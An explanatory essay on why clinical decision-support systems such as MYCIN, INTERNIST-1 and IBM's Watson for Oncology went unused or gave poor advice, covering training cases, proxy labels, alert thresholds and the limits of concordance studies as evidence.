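# What failed clinical decision-support systems teach about specifying what users want

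## What clinical decision support is, and whose wants it serves

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, warnings or risk scores about a particular patient. Examples include a prescribing program that warns a doctor about a penicillin allergy and a chatbot that comments on a draft treatment plan. An online textbook doesn't count, because its text is the same for every patient. The idea is about as old as medical computing. *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support* (Miller, 2002) dates the first diagnostic programs to the 1950s. Many systems now run inside the electronic health record, the software clinicians use to read and write patients' notes, orders and results.

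The simplest form of clinical decision support is a rule, which pairs a condition with an action. *Computer-Based Decision Tools for Shared Therapeutic Decision-making in Oncology* gives an example from an early cancer program: if there is evidence that the disease has extended, refer the patient to the lymphoma clinic. Rules often act while the doctor is entering an order. In a 1999 trial by David Bates and colleagues, which Miller summarises, a reminder appeared when a doctor ordered a laboratory test that looked redundant, and doctors cancelled 300 of the 437 tests flagged.

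A risk score uses age, vital signs and blood results to estimate the chance of an event, such as a cardiac arrest within a day. It usually runs in the background, between visits to the bedside. An image reader returns a finding from a scan or photograph, after a technician has taken the image and before anyone has told the patient the result. A treatment recommender ranks the possible therapies after a diagnosis. One example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was trained on cases invented by a few doctors. A language-model adviser takes free text and returns prose, and a clinician can use it at almost any point, from the first complaint to the final note.

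*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* cites evidence that family doctors may miss a cancer if they do not consider it early in the visit. Even a correct list of possible diagnoses may come too late if it appears after the doctor has settled on one.

### Where a system's specification is set

A system's specification consists of the training examples, target, thresholds and tests that together define what counts as a good output. No single document contains all of these, and different people decide different parts, often months apart. A hypothetical example is a hospital system that warns of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

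The engineers begin with training cases. They may use several years of the hospital's own records or, if access to those is slow, ask specialists to write descriptions of invented patients. Such a description, whether written by doctors or engineers, is called a synthetic case. It contains whatever its writer thought relevant, and it tends not to have the gaps in testing and contradictory notes found in a real chart.

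Each case then needs a label, the answer the system learns or must reproduce in a test. Records rarely show the hour a kidney began to fail, so the engineers pick a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. The natural choice is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. But creatinine rises some time after the damage, and only patients who had a blood test can receive the label. For a treatment recommender, the label is often a specialist's opinion. Developers may then report concordance, the share of cases in which the system's advice matches that of a chosen group of doctors.

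The trained model gives every patient a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which an alert fires. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will develop kidney injury. At a low threshold, the system flags 200 patients, including 40 of the 50. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is 80%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 20%. At a higher threshold, it flags 60 patients, including 24 of the 50, so sensitivity drops to 48% and positive predictive value rises to 40%. The system finds more patients at the low threshold, but four in five alerts are false, which can lead to alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing many useless ones. Hospitals have had this problem with warnings for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

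Developers often summarise a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, so it can't be used to choose between them or to estimate how many false alarms the night staff will get.

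The next step is an acceptance test. The easy version uses old records from the same hospital. External validation, which tests the model on patients from places that took no part in building it, is harder and more informative. Suppose a second hospital has half as much kidney injury, 25 cases per 1,000 patients. Even if the model separates sick patients from well ones exactly as before, the low threshold now produces 20 true alerts among about 184, and the positive predictive value falls from 20% to 11%.

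Last, the vendor has a purchase contract with the buyer, the organisation that chooses and pays for the system. The contract gives the vendor a reason to improve whatever it rewards, which might be installation by a certain date or a certain AUROC on old records. It might leave out adoption, the share of relevant occasions on which clinicians use the tool.

### Four senses of "what users want"

Everybody who worked on the kidney warning could agree that it should do what users want, and mean different things by it.

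"What users want" might mean what clinicians ask for. In 1980 the Stanford University group behind MYCIN, an early program that advised on infections, surveyed doctors at a tutorial on medical AI and a control group from the surrounding community. The group's account, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, reports that these doctors considered a program's ability to explain its reasoning the most important requirement.

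Clinicians' choices in practice can differ from their survey answers. In another study from 1980, which Miller also summarises, Clement McDonald and colleagues added literature citations to computer reminders and kept the cited articles in a nearby library. The citations did not make doctors significantly more likely to act on the reminders, and did not lead them to read the articles. A citation offers less than an explanation, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, a developer who had only the survey would probably have expected the citations to help.

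Behaviour is an imperfect guide too, because people may lack the relevant fact at the moment of choosing. McDonald had earlier run a trial with nine doctors and 390 protocols, which covered conditions that drugs treat or cause. Doctors responded to 51% of 327 events when they received a computer suggestion, and to 22% of 385 events when they did not. McDonald put many of the lapses down to human limits in processing data. If that is right, the 22% understates what the doctors would have chosen if well informed, which is a third sense of "want". (A reminder can also nag, so some of the difference may be pressure.)

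The fourth sense is what serves the patient. McDonald's percentages measure doctors' responses, not how the patients fared. Even a well-informed doctor may prefer the option that saves time or looks safer in court.

These senses differ more when several parties are involved. Suppose the kidney warning fires at three in the morning for a 71-year-old woman recovering from a hip operation. The doctor on duty, covering forty patients, wants only alerts that would change what she does next. The patient wants her kidneys protected, but she also wants to sleep and avoid a needless blood test. The hospital, as the buyer, wants shorter stays and a record showing that staff responded. The vendor wants the contract renewed, and one missed case that reaches the newspapers may hurt it more than a hundred false alarms. So the vendor favours a low threshold for alerts and the doctor a high one, while the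 patient's interest depends on facts that neither may have, such as how much an early warning improves recovery. Bates's trial of redundant tests shows a milder split between clinician and buyer, because the reminders changed what doctors did but saved only an estimated $35,000 a year in laboratory charges.

### MYCIN

MYCIN is the classic case of good advice that went unused. Shortliffe and Shah (2022), in *AI in Medicine*, trace it to Edward Shortliffe's doctoral research at Stanford in the 1970s. It was designed to advise doctors on antimicrobial drugs for patients with severe infections. Specialists, including Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, supplied its rules while discussing real cases from Stanford's wards. An expert could run a hard case, ask the program why it had reached its conclusion, correct a rule and run the case again.

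In a consultation, MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. Choosing a therapy required identifying the likely organisms, which in turn required particular facts, and the program prompted the doctor for these one at a time. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows the doctor typing short answers. The builders chose this arrangement largely because it meant the program didn't have to interpret free English. But a doctor who already knew the crucial fact had to wait for the program to prompt for it.

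*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports an unusually careful test of the program. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult real cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious-disease faculty, a fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one prescriber was a computer. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

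| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most specialists (of 10) | Cases with a treatable pathogen left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
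| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty averaged 55.5%, against MYCIN's 65%. Because there were only ten cases and MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings, the safe conclusion is that it was about as good as the specialists at this task.

The results depended on how the prescriptions were judged. The county hospital's doctors covered every treatable pathogen, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. A test that measured only coverage would have given them a perfect score. Expert ratings depended on who was on the panel, because the experts disagreed. For one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN recommended penicillin, as did four of the eight specialists. The other four wanted chloramphenicol as well and rated MYCIN's answer unacceptable.

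Yu and colleagues acknowledged that their study did not cover work on a ward, and they left open whether practising doctors would accept MYCIN and whether it would help patients. By then MYCIN was no longer being developed. It had been kept unchanged since late 1978 for demonstrations and student projects, and doctors never used it routinely in care.

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives several reasons why MYCIN was not adopted. Data on antibiotic use had shown a need for such a program, but the builders did not believe that individual doctors recognised it; most seemed satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. Using MYCIN would also have meant extra work. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of which asked for laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. On a busy machine, a consultation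 could take thirty minutes to an hour. In addition, two of the medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the builders preferred to work on new computer-science problems elsewhere. Within five years, new antibiotics had made the rules badly out of date.

Their next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors follow experimental chemotherapy plans. This time, one of the team's first tasks was to study how information moved through the oncology clinic. The program replaced a form that doctors would otherwise have filled in by hand, and took five to seven minutes to use at the terminal. Doctors chose most of what they entered and the order they entered it in, and they could change the recommended treatment. ONCOCIN entered limited use at Stanford in May 1981.

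### INTERNIST-1 and the "Greek Oracle"

Meanwhile, a more ambitious project at the University of Pittsburgh, INTERNIST-1, was meant to diagnose disease across all of internal medicine. It drew on the knowledge of Jack Myers, a celebrated diagnostician. By 1982 it held more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 possible findings (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982, *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*).

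Each finding in a disease's profile had two numbers, one for how strongly the finding suggests the disease and one for how often patients with the disease have it. A third number rated how important it is to explain the finding in any patient. The program gave each disease points for the findings it explained, then subtracted points for expected findings that were absent and for findings it left unexplained. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, for example, a biopsy added 20 points if it showed Mallory bodies (clumps of protein in liver cells) and subtracted 7 if it didn't. The program chose a disease once that disease led its nearest competitor by 90 points. Otherwise it asked more questions.

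INTERNIST-1's builders tested it on 19 difficult published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. They had considered 42 cases but excluded those with a major diagnosis missing from the program's knowledge base, so the test overstated its coverage. Of the 19 patients' 43 major diagnoses, INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, the hospital's clinicians got 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for publication got 35. The clinicians thus did better than the program in the 1982 figures, although Shortliffe and Shah write that the program diagnosed more of these cases than the treating doctors did. Miller and colleagues themselves concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use. Its most common error was attributing a finding to the wrong cause.

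INTERNIST-1 would have been impractical even if it had been more accurate. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that one case took a clinician 60 to 90 minutes. The clinician had to translate the patient's findings into the program's fixed vocabulary, enter them and then watch the analysis run. Only people with an account on a shared research computer at Stanford could use the program.

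Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, blamed the "oracle" view of what a diagnostic system is for, in which the doctor gives the machine a patient's facts, answers its questions and receives a verdict. Shortliffe, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, agrees with the objections that this model wastes the doctor's special skill in observing patients and denies the doctor control over which part of the program's knowledge to apply, and when. Miller's history adds that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when they face a difficult case. They get stuck at a particular step. A program that redoes the whole diagnosis takes an hour of their time to give help that they mostly don't need.

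Their replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept INTERNIST-1's knowledge base and repackaged it as a set of small tools for a personal computer. A doctor could ask which diseases resemble gout, or enter four findings (fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count) and get a ranked list of 135 possibilities, headed by an infection of the heart's lining. Answers took from seconds to a few minutes. The change also altered what a fair test would be. In his 2002 slides, Miller argued that evaluators should measure the doctor and the program together, and that the pair should aim to do better than either alone. By that standard, MYCIN's blinded trial was careful but inadequate, because it assessed the program without a doctor using it.

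QMR became a commercial product, but dropping the oracle model did not bring diagnostic programs into general use, so the argument explains less than it first seems to. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, conceded that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, though many simple ones were everywhere. Porat, Delaney and Kostopoulou (2017), in *The impact of a diagnostic decision support system on the consultation*, wrote that such systems were still not widely used, mainly because they were hard to use and poorly integrated with clinical work and the health record. The programs that Miller listed in 2002 as having spread were narrow ones that interpret heart tracings, blood gases and lung-function tests. A program that prints a reading of a heart tracing fits the oracle model closely, but it gets the tracing straight from the recorder, so the doctor types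 nothing and loses no time. Perhaps the time and effort of consulting a program mattered more than whether the doctor or the program was in charge.

### Three candidate explanations

Later systems failed with far better computers and far more data, and there are three main candidates for the reason.

One possible cause of failure is training on invented or expert-written cases. A system built this way learns what the case writers believe patients are like. If this is what went wrong, its advice should look sound on similar cases but odd or unsafe on real patients. Myers's team knew the limits of such cases. They checked every new disease profile against an artificial textbook case, then moved on to difficult published and local cases. Miller's slides include a general warning: "Beware of KBs [knowledge bases] built by committees of experts sitting in armchairs".

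Systems can also fail because developers misread what clinicians needed. Liu, Wyatt and Altman (2006), in *Decision tools in health care*, complain that some developers build advanced systems with little relevance to the real world, and that others never establish whether a clinical need exists. The sign of this failure is accurate advice with low adoption.

Organisational pressure is the remaining possible explanation. A funder, vendor, manager or buyer wants a system built, sold or kept running for reasons of their own. Evidence for this would be that people knew of a fault and went ahead anyway, or that the design served whoever was paying.

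The three can work together, which makes them hard to separate. A deadline is a good reason to have doctors write cases instead of waiting a year for records, so invented cases in a system's history may result from pressure. Asking what would have happened if one thing had been different helps to separate them. It is fairly clear that even if MYCIN's rules had come from a million real records, a doctor would still have needed up to an hour at a terminal to get advice that most doctors did not think they needed.

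## Watson for Oncology: treatment advice learned from a few doctors' invented cases

Watson for Oncology suggested treatments for cancer patients, and IBM sold it to hospitals from about 2015. It was named after the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. After the broadcast, customers wanted a Watson of their own, but IBM had little to sell them (Lohr, 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*). The company chose to focus on health care, starting with cancer. In 2012 it made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, whose doctors would train the system.

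Much of what outsiders know about that training comes from STAT, a medical news outlet. Its reporters interviewed dozens of doctors and IBM executives for a first investigation in September 2017, which Scientific American also published as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (July 2018) describes two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, an oncologist and deputy health chief of IBM's Watson Health division, gave in June and July 2017. The reporters saw only portions of the slides, and Norden, who had since left IBM, declined to discuss them.

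IBM called the 2018 story "not an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). It said that it had issued 11 software releases in the past year, some of them adding national treatment guidelines, and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products. This is a fair response to criticism based on year-old slides, but it doesn't contradict what Norden wrote about how the system had learned.

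### What hospitals put in and got back

A hospital described each patient to Watson as a list of attributes. The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, put the number at more than 100. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) reports 270 in the breast cancer module, including family history, other illnesses, tumour features and earlier treatments. IBM said the software could extract much of this information from a patient's notes if a clinician checked the result, but hospitals that had not linked Watson to their electronic health records had to type more of the information in.

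At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patient data, then clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". In 2022, with IBM funding, Emani, Rui and colleagues reviewed doctors' experience with the product in *Physicians' Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment*. They report that staff at Manipal Hospitals in India at first needed 20 minutes to collect and enter the data for a patient whose cancer had not spread, and 12 minutes after practising on ten cases. Watson then took a median of 40 seconds to respond. Data entry had also been a problem for MYCIN's users, although at Jupiter a nurse did the typing.

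Watson responded with a set of treatments marked green for recommended, orange for worth considering, or red for not recommended. The recommendations came from the training that the New York doctors provided, and a separate search found articles to go with them. Watson displayed these articles and other supporting evidence beside each option, which made it easy to assume that the software had based its recommendations on the literature.

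Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, sometimes asked Watson about a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Watson recommended a taxane, a chemotherapy drug that he normally used only when the cancer had spread to the nodes. The study supporting the recommendation was also about patients with cancer in the nodes. Kang couldn't find out why Watson had chosen the drug, because the program had no way to explain its choice.

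### How the doctors trained it

STAT's reporters watched a training session for bladder cancer. Five IBM engineers met with three oncologists, who specialised in surgery, radiation and drug treatment. The group went through clinical situations one by one and decided which treatments to colour green. When they discussed a cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, the surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and someone raised the option of more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The group had to pick the colours even though, as the radiation oncologist Marisa Kollmeier said, there was little evidence to go on and not every decision had a randomised trial behind it.

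According to Norden's slides, the training cases were synthetic patients that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had devised with IBM's engineers. One or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer. By July 2017 it had been trained on 635 cases of lung cancer and 106 of ovarian cancer, the largest and smallest totals among the eight cancers on the slides. Nobody had consulted a statistician about how many cases it needed. If the 106 ovarian cases had mirrored real patients, a complication that affects one patient in fifty would have appeared in about two of them.

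The accounts differ in some details. The bladder cancer session had three doctors, so "one or two" may be approximate. In 2017 the reporters understood that later sessions would add real patients from the hospital, but Memorial Sloan Kettering said that real cases had come first, in 2014, and that IBM then decided synthetic ones suited the task better. In both accounts, each case was labeled with the treatment that the hospital's doctors preferred, so Watson did not learn from whether patients lived or died.

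IBM gave a different impression. In 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, said at a company event that Watson had ingested all of the hospital's data, including historic patients and results. An IBM web page from February 2017 mentioned thousands of historical cases. Some customers were confused about what they had bought. The head of thoracic oncology at Jupiter said he told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation".

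### The bleeding patient

In the best-known error in Norden's slides, Watson recommended combination chemotherapy plus bevacizumab (Avastin) for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of serious bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause severe or fatal haemorrhage, and its packaging carried a prominent warning against giving it to patients with serious bleeding.

This would have been ordinary advice for many lung cancer patients. In the study by Suwanvecho and colleagues, a panel of Thai oncologists accepted two chemotherapy drugs plus bevacizumab for a 70-year-old with advanced lung cancer. They rejected the same combination for another patient, citing the risk of bleeding and the price. So Watson's answer for the 65-year-old was probably standard advice that didn't account for the one fact that ruled it out.

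Watson may have made this error because no training case combined lung cancer with severe bleeding, or because one did and the model gave the bleeding too little weight. STAT's report does not establish which. Either could also have happened with real patients' records, which might have included few such cases because the combination is unusual. A doctor writing cases could have added a dozen in an afternoon. A fixed rule never to recommend bevacizumab for a patient with severe bleeding would have prevented the error. The error is therefore better evidence of a missing safety check than of a problem with synthetic cases.

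Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation arose while IBM was testing the system, and that no real patient received it. STAT found no mention of patient harm in the slides. If the hospital is right, testing worked as it should in this case. But hospitals in several countries were already using the product, and Norden's slides refer to "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", some of which customers had found.

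The hospital added that Watson was meant to supplement a doctor's judgement, which is a reasonable safeguard when the doctor is an oncologist. But UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital employed no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost 100% of the time.

### Invented patients and recorded preferences

"Synthetic data," which became the short explanation for what went wrong, covers two separate faults: the patients were invented, and the labels recorded a few specialists' preferences. Either can occur without the other. If the trainers had taken a real woman's chart, hidden her treatment and asked the same two doctors to choose one, the label would still have been two people's opinion. If they had instead invented a patient and copied her treatment from a national guideline, the label would have reflected a large committee's judgment.

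Most of the complaints were about the labels. According to Norden's slides, Memorial Sloan Kettering's recommendations differed from those of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines many American oncologists use, and sometimes rested on an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". The hospital's trainers were open about their influence. Andrew Seidman, one of their leaders, called it "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that long experience is the next best thing where no trial exists, and that doctors who rarely see a particular cancer should benefit from it.

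This is a good argument for recording expert preferences, and a poor one for giving them the same colour as everything else. A doctor in another country could not tell from a green label whether a large trial supported the treatment or whether three people around a table in Manhattan had leaned that way. MYCIN's evaluators had already found eight specialists split evenly over one case of meningitis, so a label from one or two experts can easily turn out differently if someone else writes it. (The same is true of the scoring rubrics that physicians now write for chatbots.)

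There is less evidence about the invented patients, but two cases are suggestive. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) describes a Chinese patient with colon cancer whose blood test pointed to poor kidney function. Watson ruled out a standard drug combination. The doctors suspected a temporary abnormality, repeated the test a week later, got a better result and gave the drugs. Another patient had lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended the standard chemotherapy and radiation, but the doctors feared this would make the tuberculosis spread rapidly, so they treated the tuberculosis first. Real charts often include misleading test results and unrelated infections, which people tend to leave out when they write cases. Still, nobody has traced either recommendation to the training set, and a real chart reduced to one day's attributes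 would not have shown that the kidney result was temporary either.

### Would real records have been better?

Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the synthetic cases by arguing that standards of care change quickly, so historical records may not reflect the newest ones. It added that records show only how the hospital treated each patient, while a synthetic case can include other good treatment options.

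The point about speed is sound. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, described a week in which one conference presentation changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer. In the Thai study, a panel met in 2019 to judge treatments given in 2017 and 2018. In one case of rectal cancer, it found both the doctor's choice and Watson's out of date.

The treatment in an old record goes out of date, but the patient's age, tumour and failing kidneys remain realistic. The trainers could have kept the real patients' records and relabelled them with current treatments, listing as many acceptable options as they liked. That would have taken doctors' time, as inventing cases did.

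Inventing cases also failed to keep Watson current. Norden's slides described it as slow to adapt to new findings and guidelines. Kris conceded that updating it had been a struggle, because the trainers had to enter new literature and cases for each change.

Jonathan Chen, a Stanford informatics researcher, told STAT that he would want validation that the synthetic cases represented actual patients, a more useful standard than whether the cases were real or invented. IBM could have compared the ages, other illnesses and test results of the synthetic and actual patients. It could then have run the trained system on several hundred past patients and had outside oncologists judge the answers without knowing their source.

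Real patient records would have shown complications about as often as they occur, and would have reflected the decisions of many more doctors than one or two per cancer. But those doctors would all have worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, so Watson would still have learned that hospital's habits. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics, pointed out that the training ignored the economic and social problems of patients in poorer countries. Records from a hospital with generally affluent patients would not have fixed that.

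Using survival as the label instead of the doctors' choice would have created a different problem. Doctors tend to give the harshest treatments to patients strong enough to bear them, so those treatments can look better in old records than they are.

### The remedies proposed inside IBM

Norden's presentation offered two ways to improve the system. IBM could add more cases, so that the training reflected Memorial Sloan Kettering's "practice patterns", with statisticians setting the minimum number of cases. Or it could base the recommendations on standard guidelines, adapt them to each country and mark separately where the hospital's practice differed.

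Adding cases would have filled gaps in coverage but left the doctors' preferences in place. Adopting guidelines would have done more to reduce the influence of those preferences, and labeling the hospital's own approaches would have let doctors elsewhere discount them. But guidelines help least where evidence is thin, as with the bladder cancers that persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy.

Norden also suggested that IBM's joint work with Cota, a company that compares cancer patients with past ones, could expose Watson to real-world evidence. He took a job at Cota that August, so his support for the idea deserves somewhat less weight.

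STAT could not establish whether IBM adopted any of this. But IBM mentioned national guidelines in its reply, and Watson included those of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network by the time of the Thai study, which makes the study a rough test of the guideline remedy. Suwanvecho and colleagues, who included MYCIN's creator, Edward Shortliffe, worked at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok and at IBM, which paid for the research. They paired Watson's green option with the treatment each patient had actually received. The two were the same in 166 of the 313 pairs. Four oncologists from the hospital judged the other 147 pairs without knowing which treatment had come from Watson, a form of blinding similar to that in MYCIN's trial.

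The panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 pairs and the doctor's in 47, including 28 pairs in which it rejected both. When both were acceptable but the panel preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the doctor's 14 times. "Acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practices, which favoured the local doctors, but the researchers also left out cases in which Watson's options weren't available in Thailand, which favoured Watson. About a quarter of Watson's green options (75 of 313) failed the local review, even though the system had guidelines built in.

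Adapting Watson to local practice could make it redundant. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad, said that oncologists there followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer and saw little point in training Watson to give them the same advice.

### The concordance studies

IBM's main public evidence for Watson was concordance, meaning how often its options matched doctors' decisions. In a typical study, researchers entered past patients' details into Watson and compared its options with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss difficult cases. Most studies counted a match if Watson showed the board's treatment in green (recommended) or orange (for consideration).

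The Indian breast cancer figures in the table come from Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, and from a critique by Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects the other Indian results and the Thai ones. The Shanghai result is from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, and Zhou and colleagues report the Chinese lung cancer study. Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020), in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, cover Denmark and South Korea.

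| Country | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| India | 638 breast cancers | 93% after a second review; 73% before it; 46% counting green options only |
| India | Lung, rectal and colon cancers | 96%, 93% and 81% |
| Thailand | 590 cases of nine cancers | 81% for past cases, 80% for new ones |
| China (Shanghai) | 250 colorectal cancers | 91% |
| China | 149 lung cancers | 66% |
| South Korea | Pilot studies at several hospitals | About 40% |
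| Denmark | 31 virtual patients | About a third |

Zhou and colleagues also pooled studies from India, China and South Korea. Seven of the studies, with 1,738 patients, gave a full breakdown. Watson coloured the doctors' treatment green in 55% of cases, orange in 29% and red in nearly 10%. In the remaining 6%, the doctors' treatment was not among Watson's options.

In the study of 638 breast cancers, the headline agreement rate depended on which of Watson's options counted as a match and whether the doctors reconsidered their decisions. The tumour board at Manipal Hospitals had chosen the treatments between 2014 and 2016, and the researchers ran the same patients through Watson in 2016. Watson's green options matched the board's choice in 46% of cases. Adding the orange options raised the figure to 73%. Because treatments had changed in the meantime, the researchers then took the mismatches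 back to the board for a second, blinded opinion, and agreement reached 93%.

Coiera, a specialist in health informatics, objected that the board did not re-review the cases that had matched. It might have changed its mind about some of those too, creating new mismatches. Because it reviewed only the disagreements, the agreement rate could not fall. About 170 cases were re-reviewed, and about 130 of them became matches. Coiera also objected to counting orange options as matches without giving the length of the list, since a long enough list will contain almost any reasonable treatment.

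He noted that the study left out four rare types of breast cancer that Watson had not been trained on. The Chinese lung cancer study likewise dropped 33 of its original 182 patients because Watson did not support their cases. If those patients had been counted as disagreements, agreement would have been about 54% instead of 66%.

In his slides, Norden made a similar complaint about concordance studies in general, writing that they had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He added that sophisticated customers would want prospective evidence that Watson improved costs, quality of care and compliance with guidelines, and that the system as it stood was unlikely to affect any of these. He also warned that a rigorous study would be "very high-risk" with the product already on sale, because it could embarrass IBM or seriously damage the business.

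Norden had been more positive in public. He co-wrote the Indian breast cancer paper, and Fierce Biotech's *Study: IBM Watson agrees with cancer docs on treatment options 90% of the time* reports that he said the 90% figure in the paper's early results validated the system as useful. He may have changed his mind in between. But the slides show that a senior IBM doctor knew the evidence was weak and saw a commercial reason not to collect better evidence.

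### Why agreement varied

Much of the variation came from differences between countries. Rigshospitalet, a leading hospital in Copenhagen, dropped its Watson project. Its oncologists told IBM that Watson put too much weight on American studies and too little on European and international ones. One told Tupasela and Di Nucci that Europeans completely discarded some studies that the Americans treated as important.

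In China, agreement between Watson and doctors depended heavily on access to drugs. Doctors there often used two domestic drugs in place of the lung cancer drugs that Watson suggested. The researchers who ran the lung cancer study said that adding those two to Watson's options would have raised agreement from 66% to 93%. Cost also caused disagreement. Watson recommended trastuzumab for patients with a certain type of breast cancer, but many Chinese patients couldn't afford it and had chemotherapy first. In South Korea, researchers found that the national insurance system didn't cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

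Some of the gap was related to the patients' age. In India, agreement was lower for most age groups over 45 than for younger women. Coiera suspected that doctors were considering patients' other illnesses and whether aggressive treatment made sense at their age.

A concordance rate therefore largely measures how closely a hospital's guidelines, drugs, budgets and patients resemble those of Memorial Sloan Kettering. A low rate may equally mean that Watson's advice was bad or that it was sensible in New York but useless in Wuhan.

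### Why agreement can't show benefit

Tupasela and Di Nucci describe four possibilities. Watson and the doctors may agree on the best treatment, or they may agree on a poor one, in which case a high concordance score creates false confidence. If they disagree, either Watson or the doctors may be right. A concordance study can't show whether an agreed treatment was good or who was right in a disagreement, because it doesn't record what happened to the patients.

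A concordance study also counts against Watson every case in which it improves treatment. When Watson agrees with the doctor, the patient gets the treatment she would have had anyway, so treatment can improve only when Watson gives a different, better answer and the doctor accepts it. A system with a perfect concordance score would not have changed any patient's treatment.

(It might still have saved time. S.P. Somashekhar, who led the Indian study, said that for every case the tumour board discussed there were five it couldn't get to. A fast substitute for the board would be valuable there, provided that its advice was good.)

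MRDM, a Dutch company, was working with IBM to bring Watson to hospitals in the Netherlands. Its head of strategy, Vincent The, told STAT that the company had no interest in concordance and that he wanted to know "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking". He thought Watson was maturing but had not yet reached the level MRDM needed.

Some studies measured whether Watson changed doctors' decisions. Emani and colleagues describe one in which an Indian tumour board revised its treatment in 136 of 1,000 cases after seeing Watson's information. In 55% of those, Watson had supplied recent evidence about newer treatments. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite another, on high-risk breast cancer, in which using Watson changed 5% of decisions and raised adherence to guidelines from 89% to 97%. These results are much better evidence of Watson's value than concordance, and they count against the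 idea that it was useless to specialists. But they don't show whether patients' health improved, and in 2021 Suwanvecho and colleagues called for long-term studies of that.

Emani and colleagues report a survey of 51 Chinese oncologists who had used Watson, 86% of whom approved of its quality. These doctors seem to have valued it more for learning and reference than for treatment advice. Of the six uses they rated, medical education (8.1 out of 10) and help with the literature (7.7) scored highest, and decision support (6.4) scored lowest.

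### "Bought it for marketing"

Jupiter Medical Center was one of only two American hospitals that had adopted Watson for Oncology by September 2017. STAT's reporters saw Watson recommend a chemotherapy regimen there for a 73-year-old with lung cancer, but the oncologists had already identified that regimen. One of them, Sujal Shah, said that Watson's background articles made him more confident in the choice but that Watson hadn't told him anything new.

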